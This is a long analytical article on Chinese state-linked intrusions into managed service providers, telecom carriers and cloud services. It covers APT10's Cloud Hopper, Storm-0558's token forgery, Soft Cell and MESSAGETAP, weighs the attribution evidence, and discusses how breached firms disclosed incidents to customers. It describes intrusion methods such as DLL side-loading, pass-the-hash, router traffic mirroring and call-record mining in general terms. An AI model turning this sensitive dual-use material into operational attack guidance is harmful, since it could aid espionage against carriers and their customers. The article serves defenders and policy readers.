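# Chinese state campaigns against telecom carriers, cloud services and managed service providers

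## How a provider's access reaches its customers

Since at least 2014, hackers linked to the Chinese state have reached many of their targets by first breaking into the targets' service providers. The providers known to have been breached include telephone carriers, a major cloud service and firms that run other organisations' IT. The method works because a provider needs some standing access to its customers to do its job, and whoever breaks into the provider gains that access. Many AI developers are also customers of such providers, because they train and run their models on machines that other companies own.

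### Four kinds of access

A managed service provider (MSP) runs other organisations' IT systems under contract. It usually needs a trusted network connection to the customer and privileged accounts on the customer's machines, as the cybersecurity agencies of five countries explained in *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (2022), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An administrator account can typically read files, create users, install software and turn off security tools. Investigators from the consultancy PwC and the defence company BAE Systems, who helped the victims of one campaign against MSPs, called this access "unfettered" in PwC UK's *Operation Cloud Hopper*. An intruder who steals a technician's password can log in wherever the technician can. Moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network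 or a connected one is called lateral movement, and an MSP's connected networks include those of its customers.

A carrier handles its customers' traffic but normally has no passwords to their servers. It can copy, redirect or block whatever crosses its routers, and it keeps call detail records, the logs of who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which cell. Encryption hides the content of a message from the carrier but leaves most of these details visible. Carriers also run lawful intercept systems to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

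Copying traffic takes no special equipment, because many routers have a mirroring function, meant for diagnosing faults, that sends a duplicate of passing traffic to a second destination. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partners, reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have switched on this function in routers they had broken into, and have set up tunnels and new routes out of them. The same hackers used private links between providers, and between providers and customers, to get into further networks.

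A cloud provider's greatest power over its customers is probably its control of identity. When a user logs in, the provider's identity service issues a token, a signed piece of data that proves to the other services who the user is. The service signs tokens with a key, and mail or storage systems accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people without knowing their passwords. In 2023 a group known as Storm-0558 did this with a Microsoft key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the key, combined with a second flaw, gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". The provider also holds the disks that store customers' files and controls the layer of software beneath their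 virtual machines. An intruder with enough control of that layer could copy the files or the machines, unless the customer has encrypted the data with keys the provider never holds.

A data-centre operator may have no login to its tenants' systems, but it controls the doors, the power, and the cables that connect each tenant's equipment to other tenants and to carriers. This lets it cut a machine off, remove a disk or attach a device. A tenant has less access, but still gets space for equipment and a short cable to many other networks. That is why a US House inquiry in August 2026 drew attention. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reported that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network ties in the United States despite federal crackdowns, and that one of their networks appeared in routes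 to servers used by the group called Salt Typhoon. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*, also reported that the inquiry tied these footholds to Salt Typhoon's intrusions. The routing evidence is suggestive at best and does not show that the carrier took part, because internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about it.

### One break-in, many customers

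An MSP may use the same staff, management software and sometimes passwords for hundreds of clients. The NCSC and its partners tell MSPs never to reuse administrator credentials across customers, because a single stolen credential would then work for all the customers that share it. PwC UK thought that an intruder inside an MSP could move on relatively easily to "potentially thousands of other victims". A backbone router or a cloud signing key can similarly give an intruder access to many customers.

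A customer's exposure grows with each provider it depends on. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an organisation depends on three providers, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised in any given year. The chance that all three avoid compromise that year is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, which leaves a 14.3% chance that at least one is compromised. Over five years at the same rate, that chance rises to about 54%.

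The assumption that breaches at different providers are independent is weak, because providers buy edge devices (the routers, firewalls and VPN appliances that sit between a network and the internet) from the same few manufacturers. The hackers described in the NSA advisory got in through publicly known flaws in Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks products, and often attacked large numbers of vulnerable devices at once. One flaw can expose all three providers in the same week. Providers are also connected to each other, so hackers can use a breach at one to get into the next.

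Dependence between providers can lower the 14.3% chance of at least one compromise. In the extreme case, where whatever breaches one provider breaches all of them, that chance falls to 5%, but the chance of losing all three together rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 20. For an organisation that keeps a second provider as a fallback, the risk of losing providers together matters most.

A compromised provider does not always mean a compromised customer. If an intruder inside a provider goes on to this particular customer one time in five (again an invented figure), each provider contributes a 1% yearly risk and the three together about 3%. Real intruders do seem to select which customers they pursue. Storm-0558 could have opened nearly any Exchange Online mailbox, but the Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and a little over 500 people among its victims. The US Justice Department's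 *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, on the 2018 charges against two alleged members of the group APT10, describes an MSP that lost its own data and that of "certain of its clients". Customers may also prevent some intrusions by limiting an MSP's account to the systems it manages, so that the account gives no access to the rest of the network. All such counts are minimums because they include only the victims that somebody found.

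### Why the customer may see nothing

Much of the activity happens on equipment the customer does not own. If a carrier's router sends out a second copy of the customer's traffic, the customer's machines work as before and their logs do not show the copying.

An MSP intrusion may leave a record on the customer's machines, but that record looks like routine administration by a known account over a trusted connection. Many intruders add to the resemblance by living off the land, which means using tools already installed on a system instead of malware. PwC UK observed APT10 checking its connections with standard Windows commands and moving between machines by remote desktop, although the group also used plenty of malware. APT10 then took stolen files out through the MSP, over a connection the customer already trusted. On routers, some of the techniques that the NSA and its partners catalogued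 make the device log the intruder's actions under a local address, as if they had come from inside.

Sometimes a customer lacks the log that would reveal an intrusion because it has not paid for it. The US State Department discovered the 2023 mailbox thefts using a log of which mail items had been opened, which Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Even with the log, the department's analysts needed some persistence, because their custom alert rule had produced false alarms before and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have passed for normal. The thefts had begun in May, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

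The dwell time, the interval between an intruder's entry and discovery, was several weeks in this case, which is not long by the standards of this field. The NCSC and its partners warned that detection can take months and advised every organisation to keep its most important logs for at least six months. If the dwell time is longer than the period for which logs are kept, investigators may discover an intrusion but never learn how the intruder got in or what they took.

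### Espionage and prepositioning

Intruders want this access for two purposes. Espionage is the theft of information, which is useful as soon as someone reads it. Prepositioning means gaining and keeping access now so that a system can be disrupted later, perhaps in a war over Taiwan, and may involve stealing very little. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Twenty Technologies chief executive Lin (2026) described the aim of prepositioning as preserving an ability to act in a crisis. Lin also quoted that year's US intelligence assessment, which forecast that Chinese cyberattacks in a Taiwan conflict would cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport.

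Espionage and prepositioning are hard to tell apart from the outside, because the same foothold on the same router can serve either. Analysts have to infer the purpose from what the intruder does and where. An intruder who maps the controls of a water utility and ignores the email is probably prepositioning. The group known as Volt Typhoon is the standard example. In October 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that it had got into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. But *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) listed government and defence networks among the targets of the same operation, and those would also interest an intruder who was only spying.

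### Who the groups are

Security firms make up names for hacking groups, because the hackers do not publish their own. When several intrusions share malware, servers or habits, a firm's analysts treat them as the work of one group and give it a label. Microsoft uses weather terms. "Typhoon" stands for China, and the adjective before it identifies the particular group. "Storm" with four digits is a temporary label, which Microsoft replaces once it has high confidence about who or where the group is; Storm-0558 has since become Antique Typhoon. CrowdStrike calls Chinese groups "Pandas", while Google's Mandiant uses codes such as APT, for "advanced persistent threat", as CRN's *Microsoft Gives Criminal Hackers New Names Like 'Pistachio Tempest'* explained.

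These labels don't match one-to-one because each firm sees mainly what happens on its own customers' machines and defines groups from that. Microsoft, for instance, lists CrowdStrike's Emissary Panda as an alias for two separate groups, Circle Typhoon and Linen Typhoon. The two companies began matching their names in 2025 and had soon reconciled more than 80 groups, by CrowdStrike's count, but Microsoft said in *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* that they were not creating a single standard. The NSA and its partners declined to adopt the name Salt Typhoon, writing that the activity they had investigated "partially overlaps" with what firms call by that name.

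Court cases do not always clear this up. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals and described some of them as members of APT27. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers who targeted key US infrastructure charged by Justice Department* linked two of the accused to Silk Typhoon, but Microsoft does not list APT27 as an alias for that group.

Five names matter most for attacks on providers or through them. The sponsors are as alleged by governments and investigators.

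| Group | Other names | Alleged sponsor | Providers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT10 | Purple Typhoon, Stone Panda, Red Apollo, menuPass | Ministry of State Security, Tianjin bureau | MSPs |
| Volt Typhoon | Vanguard Panda, Bronze Silhouette | Chinese state, agency unspecified | Infrastructure operators, including communications firms |
| Storm-0558 | Antique Typhoon | Chinese state, agency unspecified | Cloud service (Microsoft) |
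| Salt Typhoon | Operator Panda, GhostEmperor, RedMike, UNC5807 (partial overlap) | Ministry of State Security and People's Liberation Army, through companies that serve them | Telecom carriers |
| Silk Typhoon | Hafnium, Murky Panda | Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security, through contractors | Cloud and IT service providers |

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service, and it works partly through regional bureaus such as the one in Tianjin. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has its own cyber and signals intelligence units. Private companies often do the hacking for these agencies. The Justice Department alleged that the hackers it charged in 2025 worked as freelancers or as employees of a firm called i-Soon, at the direction of the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. Lin added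 that some contractors also hack on their own initiative and sell the results to several state customers. A hacker "linked to the Chinese state" can therefore be an officer following orders or a contractor acting without orders who expects to sell the results to the state.

To link an intrusion to a state, investigators start with the techniques, malware and servers, then ask who would want the stolen material, and state their confidence in the answer. "High" confidence means that they see no viable alternative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025). PwC UK found that APT10 compiled its malware, registered its domains and did most of its intruding during working hours in UTC+8, China's time zone. Taiwan and Singapore share that time zone, so the finding is consistent with a Chinese group but not proof of one. The group's targets also matched Chinese strategic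 interests, which narrowed the possibilities further.

Evidence of that sort can indicate which country is responsible but rarely which government office. The Justice Department's 2018 charges were more specific, naming two men, the company that employed them and the MSS bureau they allegedly served. *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, records that Britain, Australia and New Zealand also attributed APT10's activity to the Chinese government, and that Chinese authorities denied supporting or directing the group. Agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, signed the 2025 advisory linking Salt Typhoon's activity to three Chinese companies that supply the PLA and the MSS.

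The Congressional Research Service gives the most weight to a court's finding of guilt, followed by a grand jury indictment and then an official's statement. Research by security firms ranks below those, and press reports that rely on unnamed officials rank lower still. An indictment is an accusation that may never come to trial. None of the 12 people charged in March 2025 was in custody when TechRadar reported the case. Governments can draw on intercepted communications that no private firm has, which is a good reason to take official statements seriously, but outsiders usually cannot check that evidence.

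## The Cloud Hopper intrusions into managed service providers, 2014–2018

PwC and BAE Systems gave the name Cloud Hopper to APT10's campaign against MSPs and their customers. US prosecutors date APT10's hacking to about 2006, and for years the group mostly sent malware directly to the companies and government agencies it wanted to spy on. The MSP campaign probably began in 2014. PwC UK rated that date "likely", which means a probability of 51–75% on its scale, and was almost certain only about activity from 2016 onwards.

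### From an email to a customer's files

The hackers usually got into an MSP's network, out of its customers' view, by emailing an employee about a subject that person might expect, with an attachment or link that installed malware. The indictment, *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018), gives an example from an earlier APT10 campaign, in which staff at a helicopter manufacturer received a Word file under the subject line "C17 Antenna problems", apparently from a communications technology company. *Ghosts in the Clouds*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Barry and Volz (2019), found that the hackers sometimes emailed administrators with high-level access and sometimes came in through a contractor's systems.

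The malware gave the hackers remote control of the MSP's machine. They used customised versions of three programs, PlugX, RedLeaves and Quasar, and hid the first two behind legitimate software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA described this method in *Intrusions Affecting Multiple Victims Across Multiple Sectors* (2017). The hackers put three files on the machine: a harmless program, a fake copy of a library that the program normally loads, and an encoded payload. When the harmless program starts, it loads the fake library, which decodes and runs the payload, so to an antivirus scanner this looks like a known program starting up. The malware then connected to internet domains, many of which imitated Windows update sites. APT10 registered about 1,300 domains for the campaign, according to the indictment, and used a type of hosting that let it point a domain at a new server without changing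 anything on the infected machine.

From there, the hackers ran password-stealing tools against the domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network. In most cases PwC UK saw, the stolen MSP credentials had administrator rights.

An MSP's technicians typically reach customers' computers through jump servers, which connect the MSP's network to the customer's. *Western technology firms targeted by Chinese threat actors* (2019), a memo by CERT-EU, the European Union's cyber response team, drew on press reports and described the system administrator in charge of those servers as the hackers' real target inside an MSP. With the right password, the hackers could open a remote desktop session on a customer's computer just as a technician would. They did not need to install malware there, so the customer's antivirus software had none to detect.

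The hackers compressed the files they wanted into archives, which they often left in the Recycle Bin, a folder that few administrators inspect. They copied the archives back to the MSP with Robocopy, a standard Microsoft tool, or with a common file-transfer program, sometimes renamed after a Windows system file. A customer's firewall would have recorded a transfer to its own IT supplier. Some archives passed through another customer's network on the way, and Barry and Volz reported that one firm found it was storing stolen data from at least five companies. APT10 usually deleted the archives afterwards, so many victims could not work out what they had lost.

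The hackers were not always skilful. PwC UK watched one of them spend more than an hour trying to connect out from a machine that had no internet access. A source told Reuters that some behaved like "drunken burglars", getting lost in corporate systems and grabbing files apparently at random. These differences in skill suggest that several teams were involved. Kris McConkey, who led PwC's investigation, described a "Tuesday team" that came in to check that the stolen passwords still worked. Another group often arrived a few days later to take the data.

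### The PwC and BAE Systems investigation

McConkey's team found the campaign in early 2016, during a routine security audit of an international consulting firm. The intruders had entered through the firm's cloud provider. The team thought this was an oddity until it saw the same pattern at other clients. It then split into one group that removed intruders and another that collected intelligence on where they might go next. BAE Systems explained in *APT10* (2017) that it had been investigating intrusions at several large MSPs since late 2016. The two firms pooled their evidence, worked with the NCSC to notify MSPs and known victims, and published their findings in April 2017.

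Their report shows targets in 15 countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Finland, France, India, Japan, Norway, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Thailand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The targets were in nine sectors, including mining, pharmaceuticals, engineering, retail and government. The firms also described a separate APT10 campaign that attacked Japanese organisations directly, using emails that pretended to come from bodies such as the foreign ministry.

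The case for a China-based group rested partly on its working hours. The registration times of APT10's domains matched a Chinese office day, including a two-hour midday break that US prosecutors had also found in an earlier case against a Chinese military unit. The ChChes malware family did not fit this pattern. PwC UK suggested that a developer might have written it as a side project, or that the group was trying to confuse investigators. Both explanations are possible, but because exceptions can be explained so easily, the pattern is weaker evidence than it appears in the charts. The firm rated a Chinese base "highly likely", or 76–90%, and noted that its ratings did not come from statistical analysis.

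New domains led to the same server addresses as older ones, in a chain that went back to addresses the security firm FireEye had published in 2014. In the Japanese campaign, the domains were registered under different names and American street addresses, yet the examples PwC UK listed all used one name server. This is good evidence that a single group ran the old and new operations, but it does not place that group in China. The attribution to China therefore depends heavily on the group's hours of activity and choice of targets.

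According to the indictment, APT10 moved to new malware variants and new domains shortly after a private firm published the group's domains in April 2017. The indictment does not name the firm, but the date matches that of the report *Operation Cloud Hopper*. Anyone relying on the published lists of domains and files would soon have been looking for ones the group had replaced.

### The indictment and the allied statements

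On 20 December 2018 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong for conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and aggravated identity theft. Both allegedly worked for Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin. Prosecutors described Zhu as a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to test their security) who hacked for APT10 and recruited others. They said Zhang developed malware for the group. Both allegedly registered domains for it.

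The link to the state is the least supported part of the document. The prosecutors alleged that the two men "acted in association with" the Tianjin bureau of the MSS, but their account of the facts describes no orders, payments or meetings. They may well have held back intelligence. Former officials told Barry and Volz that the US government had hoped to name about six people, including some with direct ties to Chinese intelligence, and to impose sanctions, but settled for naming two. When Reuters reporters visited Huaying Haitai's registered address, they found a small unmarked office and a new tenant, who confirmed that the company had been there but did not know what it did. No court has tested the allegations, and both men were still at large at the end of 2019.

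Britain was more open about its confidence in the attribution. In the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, the NCSC rated APT10's responsibility for the intrusions as almost certain and its enduring relationship with the MSS as "highly likely". Ministers went further than the analysts and judged that the MSS was responsible. It was the first time Britain had publicly blamed part of the Chinese government for a cyber campaign.

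In *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018), the Australian Government also named the MSS and noted that China had reaffirmed in 2017 a promise not to steal trade secrets. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, cited a similar commitment made by the Asia-Pacific economies in 2016 in its statement *Cyber campaign attributed to China*. Japan reported continuous APT10 attacks on its companies and academic institutions, according to Security Boulevard's *‘Five Eyes’ Countries Attribute APT10 Attacks to Chinese Intelligence Service* (2018). Finland, Sweden and Denmark also issued statements. These governments share intelligence to varying degrees, so a dozen such statements probably don't all rest on independent findings.

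China rejected all of the accusations. A Reuters story in The Wire, *China Denies 'Slanderous' Economic Espionage Charges From US, Allies*, quoted the foreign ministry as saying that China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets and that American hacking of foreign governments and companies was an "open secret". Zhou (2018), in *US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says*, reported for the state-run China Daily that the ministry's spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, accused Washington of "fabricating facts out of thin air". Hua also pointed to a statement by IBM, one of the MSPs involved, that it had no evidence that sensitive data had been compromised.

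### The named providers and their customers

Neither the April 2017 report nor the indictment named the victims. Most of the names come from a Reuters investigation, *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), which drew on interviews with 30 people and hundreds of pages of internal company documents. Reuters identified eight breached providers: Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology, which HPE's services arm and Computer Sciences had merged to form in 2017. The Western officials interviewed blamed several Chinese state-backed groups, of which APT10 was the most feared, so other groups may have carried out some of the intrusions described below.

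| Customer of HPE or DXC | What Stubbs and colleagues reported | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson (Swedish telecoms equipment maker) | Five hacks in 2014–2017, at least one through HPE; altered logs and deleted files | Found no evidence that hackers used its infrastructure in a successful attack on a customer |
| Sabre (US travel booking) | In 2015, at least four HP machines dedicated to Sabre were sending large amounts of data to an outside server | Found no loss of traveller data; would not comment on other data |
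| Huntington Ingalls (US naval shipbuilder) | In early 2017, a subsidiary's computers were connecting to a server that APT10 controlled | "Confident" of no breach of its data through HPE or DXC |
| SKF (Swedish manufacturer) | HPE opened an investigation | Confirmed a breach; found no access to commercially sensitive information |
| Valmet, Syngenta and Vale (Finnish industry, Swiss biotech, Brazilian mining) | HPE opened investigations | Valmet and Syngenta declined to comment; Vale would not answer specific questions |

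Several of these replies are narrower than they first appear. Ericsson's addresses attacks on its customers, not what the hackers took from Ericsson itself. DXC told Reuters that neither it nor any customer whose systems it controlled had suffered a "material impact", but hackers could have stolen a good deal without causing one. Finding no evidence of theft also doesn't establish much when hackers have changed the logs and deleted their archives.

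HPE could not keep the hackers out. Its predecessor, Hewlett Packard, first found malicious code on a server in 2012, and outside experts traced infections back to at least January 2010. The company planned an operation to close all known footholds at once, but the hackers returned, and the cycle continued for at least five years. The hackers often took large amounts of data just before a planned eviction. Barry and Volz reported a likely reason: the hackers had got into HPE's incident response team and could watch the clean-up as it happened. The reporters also found that HPE had told customers they were clear while the hackers were re-entering those customers' networks unseen. HPE replied that it had worked on the intrusions until it was confident the hackers were gone.

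A joint effort in early 2017 was more successful, but only briefly. Security firms, MSPs and dozens of victims first planted false calendar entries suggesting that IT executives would be away for a weekend. They then cut off the hackers' access at a time when the hackers did not usually work. APT10 soon returned with new targets, including IBM.

### What customers were told

Two former HPE employees told Reuters that managers had only reluctantly given the company's investigators the access they needed, and had cautioned them against telling Sabre everything. "Limiting knowledge to the customer was key," one said. In 2016 HPE's lawyers instructed staff not to discuss an investigation codenamed White Wolf, or its effect on HPE, with anyone outside the project. HPE said that the security of customer data was always its top priority. It also told the Journal that any suggestion it had not fully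 cooperated with government authorities was "patently false", a statement that does not address what it told customers. American Airlines, however, said that HPE had notified it of an incident in 2015.

Some secrecy was defensible, because if the hackers were inside the incident response team, every extra person who knew about an eviction made it likelier that they would hear of it. That would justify a delay of days or weeks, but not never telling customers. The people and records that Stubbs and colleagues consulted pointed to fear of lawsuits and bad publicity as the motive. "We asked them to notify their customers," said Jeanette Manfra, a senior US cybersecurity official. "We can't force their hand."

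Contracts did not help customers much either. In a note to clients, also titled *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017), the law firm Bird & Bird warned that many breach-notification clauses applied only once an MSP had identified a breach, and did not require it to look for one. An MSP conducting an internal inquiry might also withhold anything that affected its liability. The firm thought the EU's new data protection rules might help customers more, but those cover only personal data, and APT10 mostly sought trade secrets.

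### Was the reach "unprecedented"?

PwC UK said the campaign gave the attackers "unprecedented potential access" to the data of MSPs and their clients, but others tend to drop the qualification when they repeat such claims. For example, Stubbs and colleagues wrote that a thorough penetration of Sabre *could* have let China follow the travel of executives and officials. CERT-EU's memo said that China "was able to" do so, although Sabre had said that it lost no traveller data.

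The potential access was very large. HPE's operation had hundreds of customers, many of whom shared the compromised machines. Barry and Volz counted at least a dozen breached providers and found hundreds of companies that had relationships with them, including Deutsche Bank and GlaxoSmithKline. These companies were exposed but not necessarily breached, and one of them, Allianz, said it had found no trace of APT10 in its systems.

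The number of confirmed intrusions is much smaller. The indictment lists 14 unnamed companies, but its wording covers computers "providing services to or belonging to" them, so in some cases the hackers may have reached only the MSP's computers. An Australian official told Reuters that the hackers had breached "a small number" of targets, but that the full total might never come out.

There is even less public evidence of actual theft. PwC UK stated that APT10 had taken a high volume of data from multiple victims, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Malicious Cyber Activity Targeting Information Technology Managed Service Providers* confirmed that the hackers had obtained sensitive client information, but neither specified which files. The most striking figures in the indictment are for thefts outside the MSP campaign. The hundreds of gigabytes from technology companies and US agencies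 were taken in the older campaign of direct attacks, and prosecutors listed the theft of personal data on more than 100,000 US Navy personnel separately from both campaigns.

"Unprecedented" fairly describes how much the hackers could have accessed, at least by the standards of 2017. The idea was not new, as PwC UK acknowledged, since criminals had robbed the retailer Target through a supplier in 2013. Whether the theft was unprecedented is unknown. Few losses are public, but that is weak evidence that the hackers took little, because the archives were deleted.

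### How the advice changed

The first official advice, in April 2017, relied heavily on the MSPs. The NCSC told customers to ask their MSP whether the attacks had affected it, and to consider changing supplier if the answer was unsatisfactory. CISA asked customers to search for the published traces of the malware and to check with their providers. Asking a provider works only if it knows it has been breached and is willing to say so.

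By October 2018 the emphasis had moved to limiting what an MSP's account could do. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Exploiting Managed Service Providers* (2018) advised customers to:

- bring the MSP in through its own encrypted connection, which ends in a zone isolated from the internal network;
- keep MSP accounts out of the domain administrator group and restrict them to the systems they manage;
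- make those accounts expire with the contract, and disable them when nobody needs them;
- keep central logs for at least a year.

CISA also suggested blocking MSP logins outside business hours where the service allowed it. How well this worked against APT10 would have depended on the customer's location. PwC UK observed the group working mainly between midnight and 10:00 UTC, which in winter is 7 p.m. to 5 a.m. in New York, so an American customer would have blocked most sessions. In London, those hours end at 10 a.m., after the working day has begun. The group could also have changed its hours to avoid the block.

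Governments mostly just changed their tone toward the MSPs. The UK government complained that some were still not taking basic security measures and called its suppliers to a meeting in early 2019. Australia declared that MSPs must be "responsible and accountable to those they serve". On disclosure, Barry and Volz reported at the end of 2019 that US homeland security officials, frustrated by the providers' resistance, were rewriting federal contracts to make them comply with future investigations. Such terms bind a provider only in its work for the government, so private customers would still have to negotiate their own.

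## Call records taken from phone carriers by other groups, 2012–2026

Salt Typhoon, which also got into American carriers' wiretap systems, is the best-known group to have spied through phone companies. Other groups with suspected links to China were doing so years earlier, in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. They mostly wanted call detail records and carriers' subscriber databases.

### What call records reveal

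Besides the numbers, times and cells, a call record can show the type of phone. The carrier's subscriber database connects each number to a SIM card, and its billing records connect it to a name and address. Suppose, as an invented example, that a spy has one week of records for an official's phone:

| When | Records | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| All week, before 08:00 and after 20:00 | 12 calls and texts | 114, a residential suburb |
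| Weekdays, 09:00–17:30 | 29 calls and texts to colleagues | 207, beside the defence ministry |
| Tuesday, 12:50 | 40-second call to number X | 207 |
| Tuesday, 18:40 | Text to a relative | 350, an outlying district |
| Friday, 13:05 | 35-second call to number X | 207 |
| Friday, 18:55 | Text to a relative | 350 |

The official probably lives in the suburb and works at the ministry, and the billing records would give the street address. Number X stands out because both calls to it were short and came a few hours before a visit to a district where the official's phone was otherwise never active. The spy looks up the records for X and finds that its phone is near a newspaper's offices during the workday. On both evenings, it also used cell 350 within ten minutes of the official's text. Two such evenings in a week suggest that the official is meeting a journalist, though one could have been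 a coincidence.

The spy has not heard any of the conversations and could be wrong about the reason for the meetings. A single cell may also cover a whole district. But the records are enough to decide whom to watch more closely, and because carriers keep old records, the spy can look back at months before anyone was interested in the official. Amit Serper, a researcher at the security firm Cybereason, said that with such records "you can build a complete picture of a person" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2019).

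Spies who take call records from a carrier don't need to infect the target's phone, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told SC Magazine. In an interview for *A Real-Life Thriller* (Satter, 2019), Cybereason's chief executive said customers might therefore never find out they had been spied on.

### Soft Cell and DeadRinger

In June 2019 Cybereason disclosed a campaign against mobile carriers that it called Soft Cell. In *Operation Soft Cell*, Levi, Dahan and Serper described how the hackers took over one carrier's network. The hackers entered through a vulnerable web server and installed a web shell, a small script that let them run commands on the server through ordinary web requests. From the machines they reached, they copied password hashes, the scrambled form in which Windows stores passwords. Windows can accept a hash in place of the password, so the hackers could use the hashes to log in to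 other machines. They gained full control of the domain controller, broke into database servers and targeted the billing servers.

The hackers also created their own administrator accounts, which let them return after a clean-up without stealing passwords again. Cybereason helped the carrier through four more waves of attack over six months. Some of the data was in a part of the network with no internet connection, so the hackers installed a relay program to send it out through other machines. Like APT10 in the Cloud Hopper intrusions, they left compressed archives in the Recycle Bin.

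The contents of those archives showed that the hackers wanted the call records of specific people, at least 20 of them according to Israel Defense's *Hackers Hit Global Telcos in Possible Chinese Espionage Campaign*. CERT-EU's *Global espionage campaign targeting the telecommunications sector* (2019) reported that the campaign reached at least ten carriers in Africa, the Middle East and Europe, while Cybereason (2019) put the number at "nearly a dozen". Levi and colleagues dated the activity to at least 2012 in their summary but to at least 2017 in their conclusion. The earlier date may refer to the group and the later one to this operation.

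Levi and colleagues said "with a high level of certainty" that the hackers were affiliated with China and probably worked for a state. Their evidence was mostly the hackers' tools and habits, which resembled those of known Chinese groups, along with domain and server registrations in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Some of the tools were freely available. The researchers thought APT10 was the most likely culprit but could not rule out a group imitating it.

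Two years later, Cybereason's *DeadRinger* (2021) no longer identified Soft Cell with APT10 and noted possible links to a different Chinese group, APT41. Cybereason still had high confidence that Soft Cell served Chinese interests. The Council on Foreign Relations, which lists Soft Cell as Gallium, recorded further attacks on Middle Eastern carriers in *Targeting of Middle Eastern telecommunications providers* (2023).

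The DeadRinger investigation covered carriers in several Southeast Asian countries, where the oldest traces of intrusion dated from 2017. The Soft Cell hackers got in through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server, and exploited some of them before they became public. Cybereason reported that the intruders then compromised billing systems containing call records. It inferred, partly from Soft Cell's earlier thefts, that they were spying on selected people.

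Cybereason found two other sets of intrusions at these carriers. It attributed one with moderate confidence to Naikon, a group that earlier research had tied to a PLA unit. It linked the other to APT27 with only low-to-moderate confidence, based on similar code in a backdoor that recorded passwords as staff logged in to their email. In one network all three sets of intruders had been active at around the same time, sometimes on the same machines. Cybereason could not tell whether they were teams within one organisation, separate groups that knew of each other, or groups unaware of each other, although its list of key findings refers to a "centralized coordinating body" directing them. The overlap is compatible with central direction but is far from proving it.

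### MESSAGETAP and the content of texts

In October 2019 FireEye disclosed MESSAGETAP, malware that went beyond call records by reading text messages as they passed through a carrier. It ran on the Linux servers that route texts to their recipients.

The hackers gave the malware a list of keywords and a list of phone numbers and IMSIs, the identity numbers that mobile networks use for their subscribers. MITRE's *MESSAGETAP* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, describes a filter that saved any message matching either list, so a keyword could catch someone the hackers had never heard of. CyberScoop's *A Chinese hacking group breached a telecom to monitor targets’ texts* describes a narrower filter, in which a message containing a keyword also had to involve a listed subscriber.

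Steve Stone of FireEye told CyberScoop that the hackers had mainly searched text messages for military and intelligence terms, reactions to protests such as those in Hong Kong, and opinions of world leaders. During the same intrusion, they searched the carrier's call-record databases for particular people. Paganini (2019) reported that these included high-ranking foreigners of interest to Chinese intelligence. The hackers could use call records to find new phone numbers for their list, then read the texts to learn what the owners were discussing. To follow different people, they only had to replace the lists.

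FireEye did not name the carrier or its country, though Stone called the country a "strategic competitor" of China. Dark Reading's *Chinese Cyber Espionage Group Steals SMS Messages via Telco Networks* reported that FireEye could not establish how the hackers had got in, and that the hackers had targeted at least four other telecom companies that year.

FireEye attributed the malware to APT41, which it described as state-sponsored, but CyberScoop and Dark Reading reported the attribution without the technical evidence for it. APT41 also steals for its own profit, so its involvement alone does not prove that a state ordered the work. But an ordinary thief would have little use for a list of military terms, so an intelligence customer is the more plausible explanation.

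### SS7 and roaming links

A breach at one carrier can expose people who have never been its customers, because carriers must answer each other's queries about subscribers for phones to work abroad. When a traveller switches on a phone in another country, the local carrier asks the home carrier to confirm the subscriber's identity. The home carrier then records which network is serving the phone so that it can forward calls there.

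Carriers exchange these messages over signalling systems that are separate from the calls. The oldest still in wide use is SS7 (Signalling System No. 7), which engineers designed in the 1970s for a few phone companies that trusted one another. It has no built-in way to check that whoever sends a request is entitled to the answer. Fourth-generation networks use a newer protocol, Diameter, but carriers still have to accept requests from their partners.

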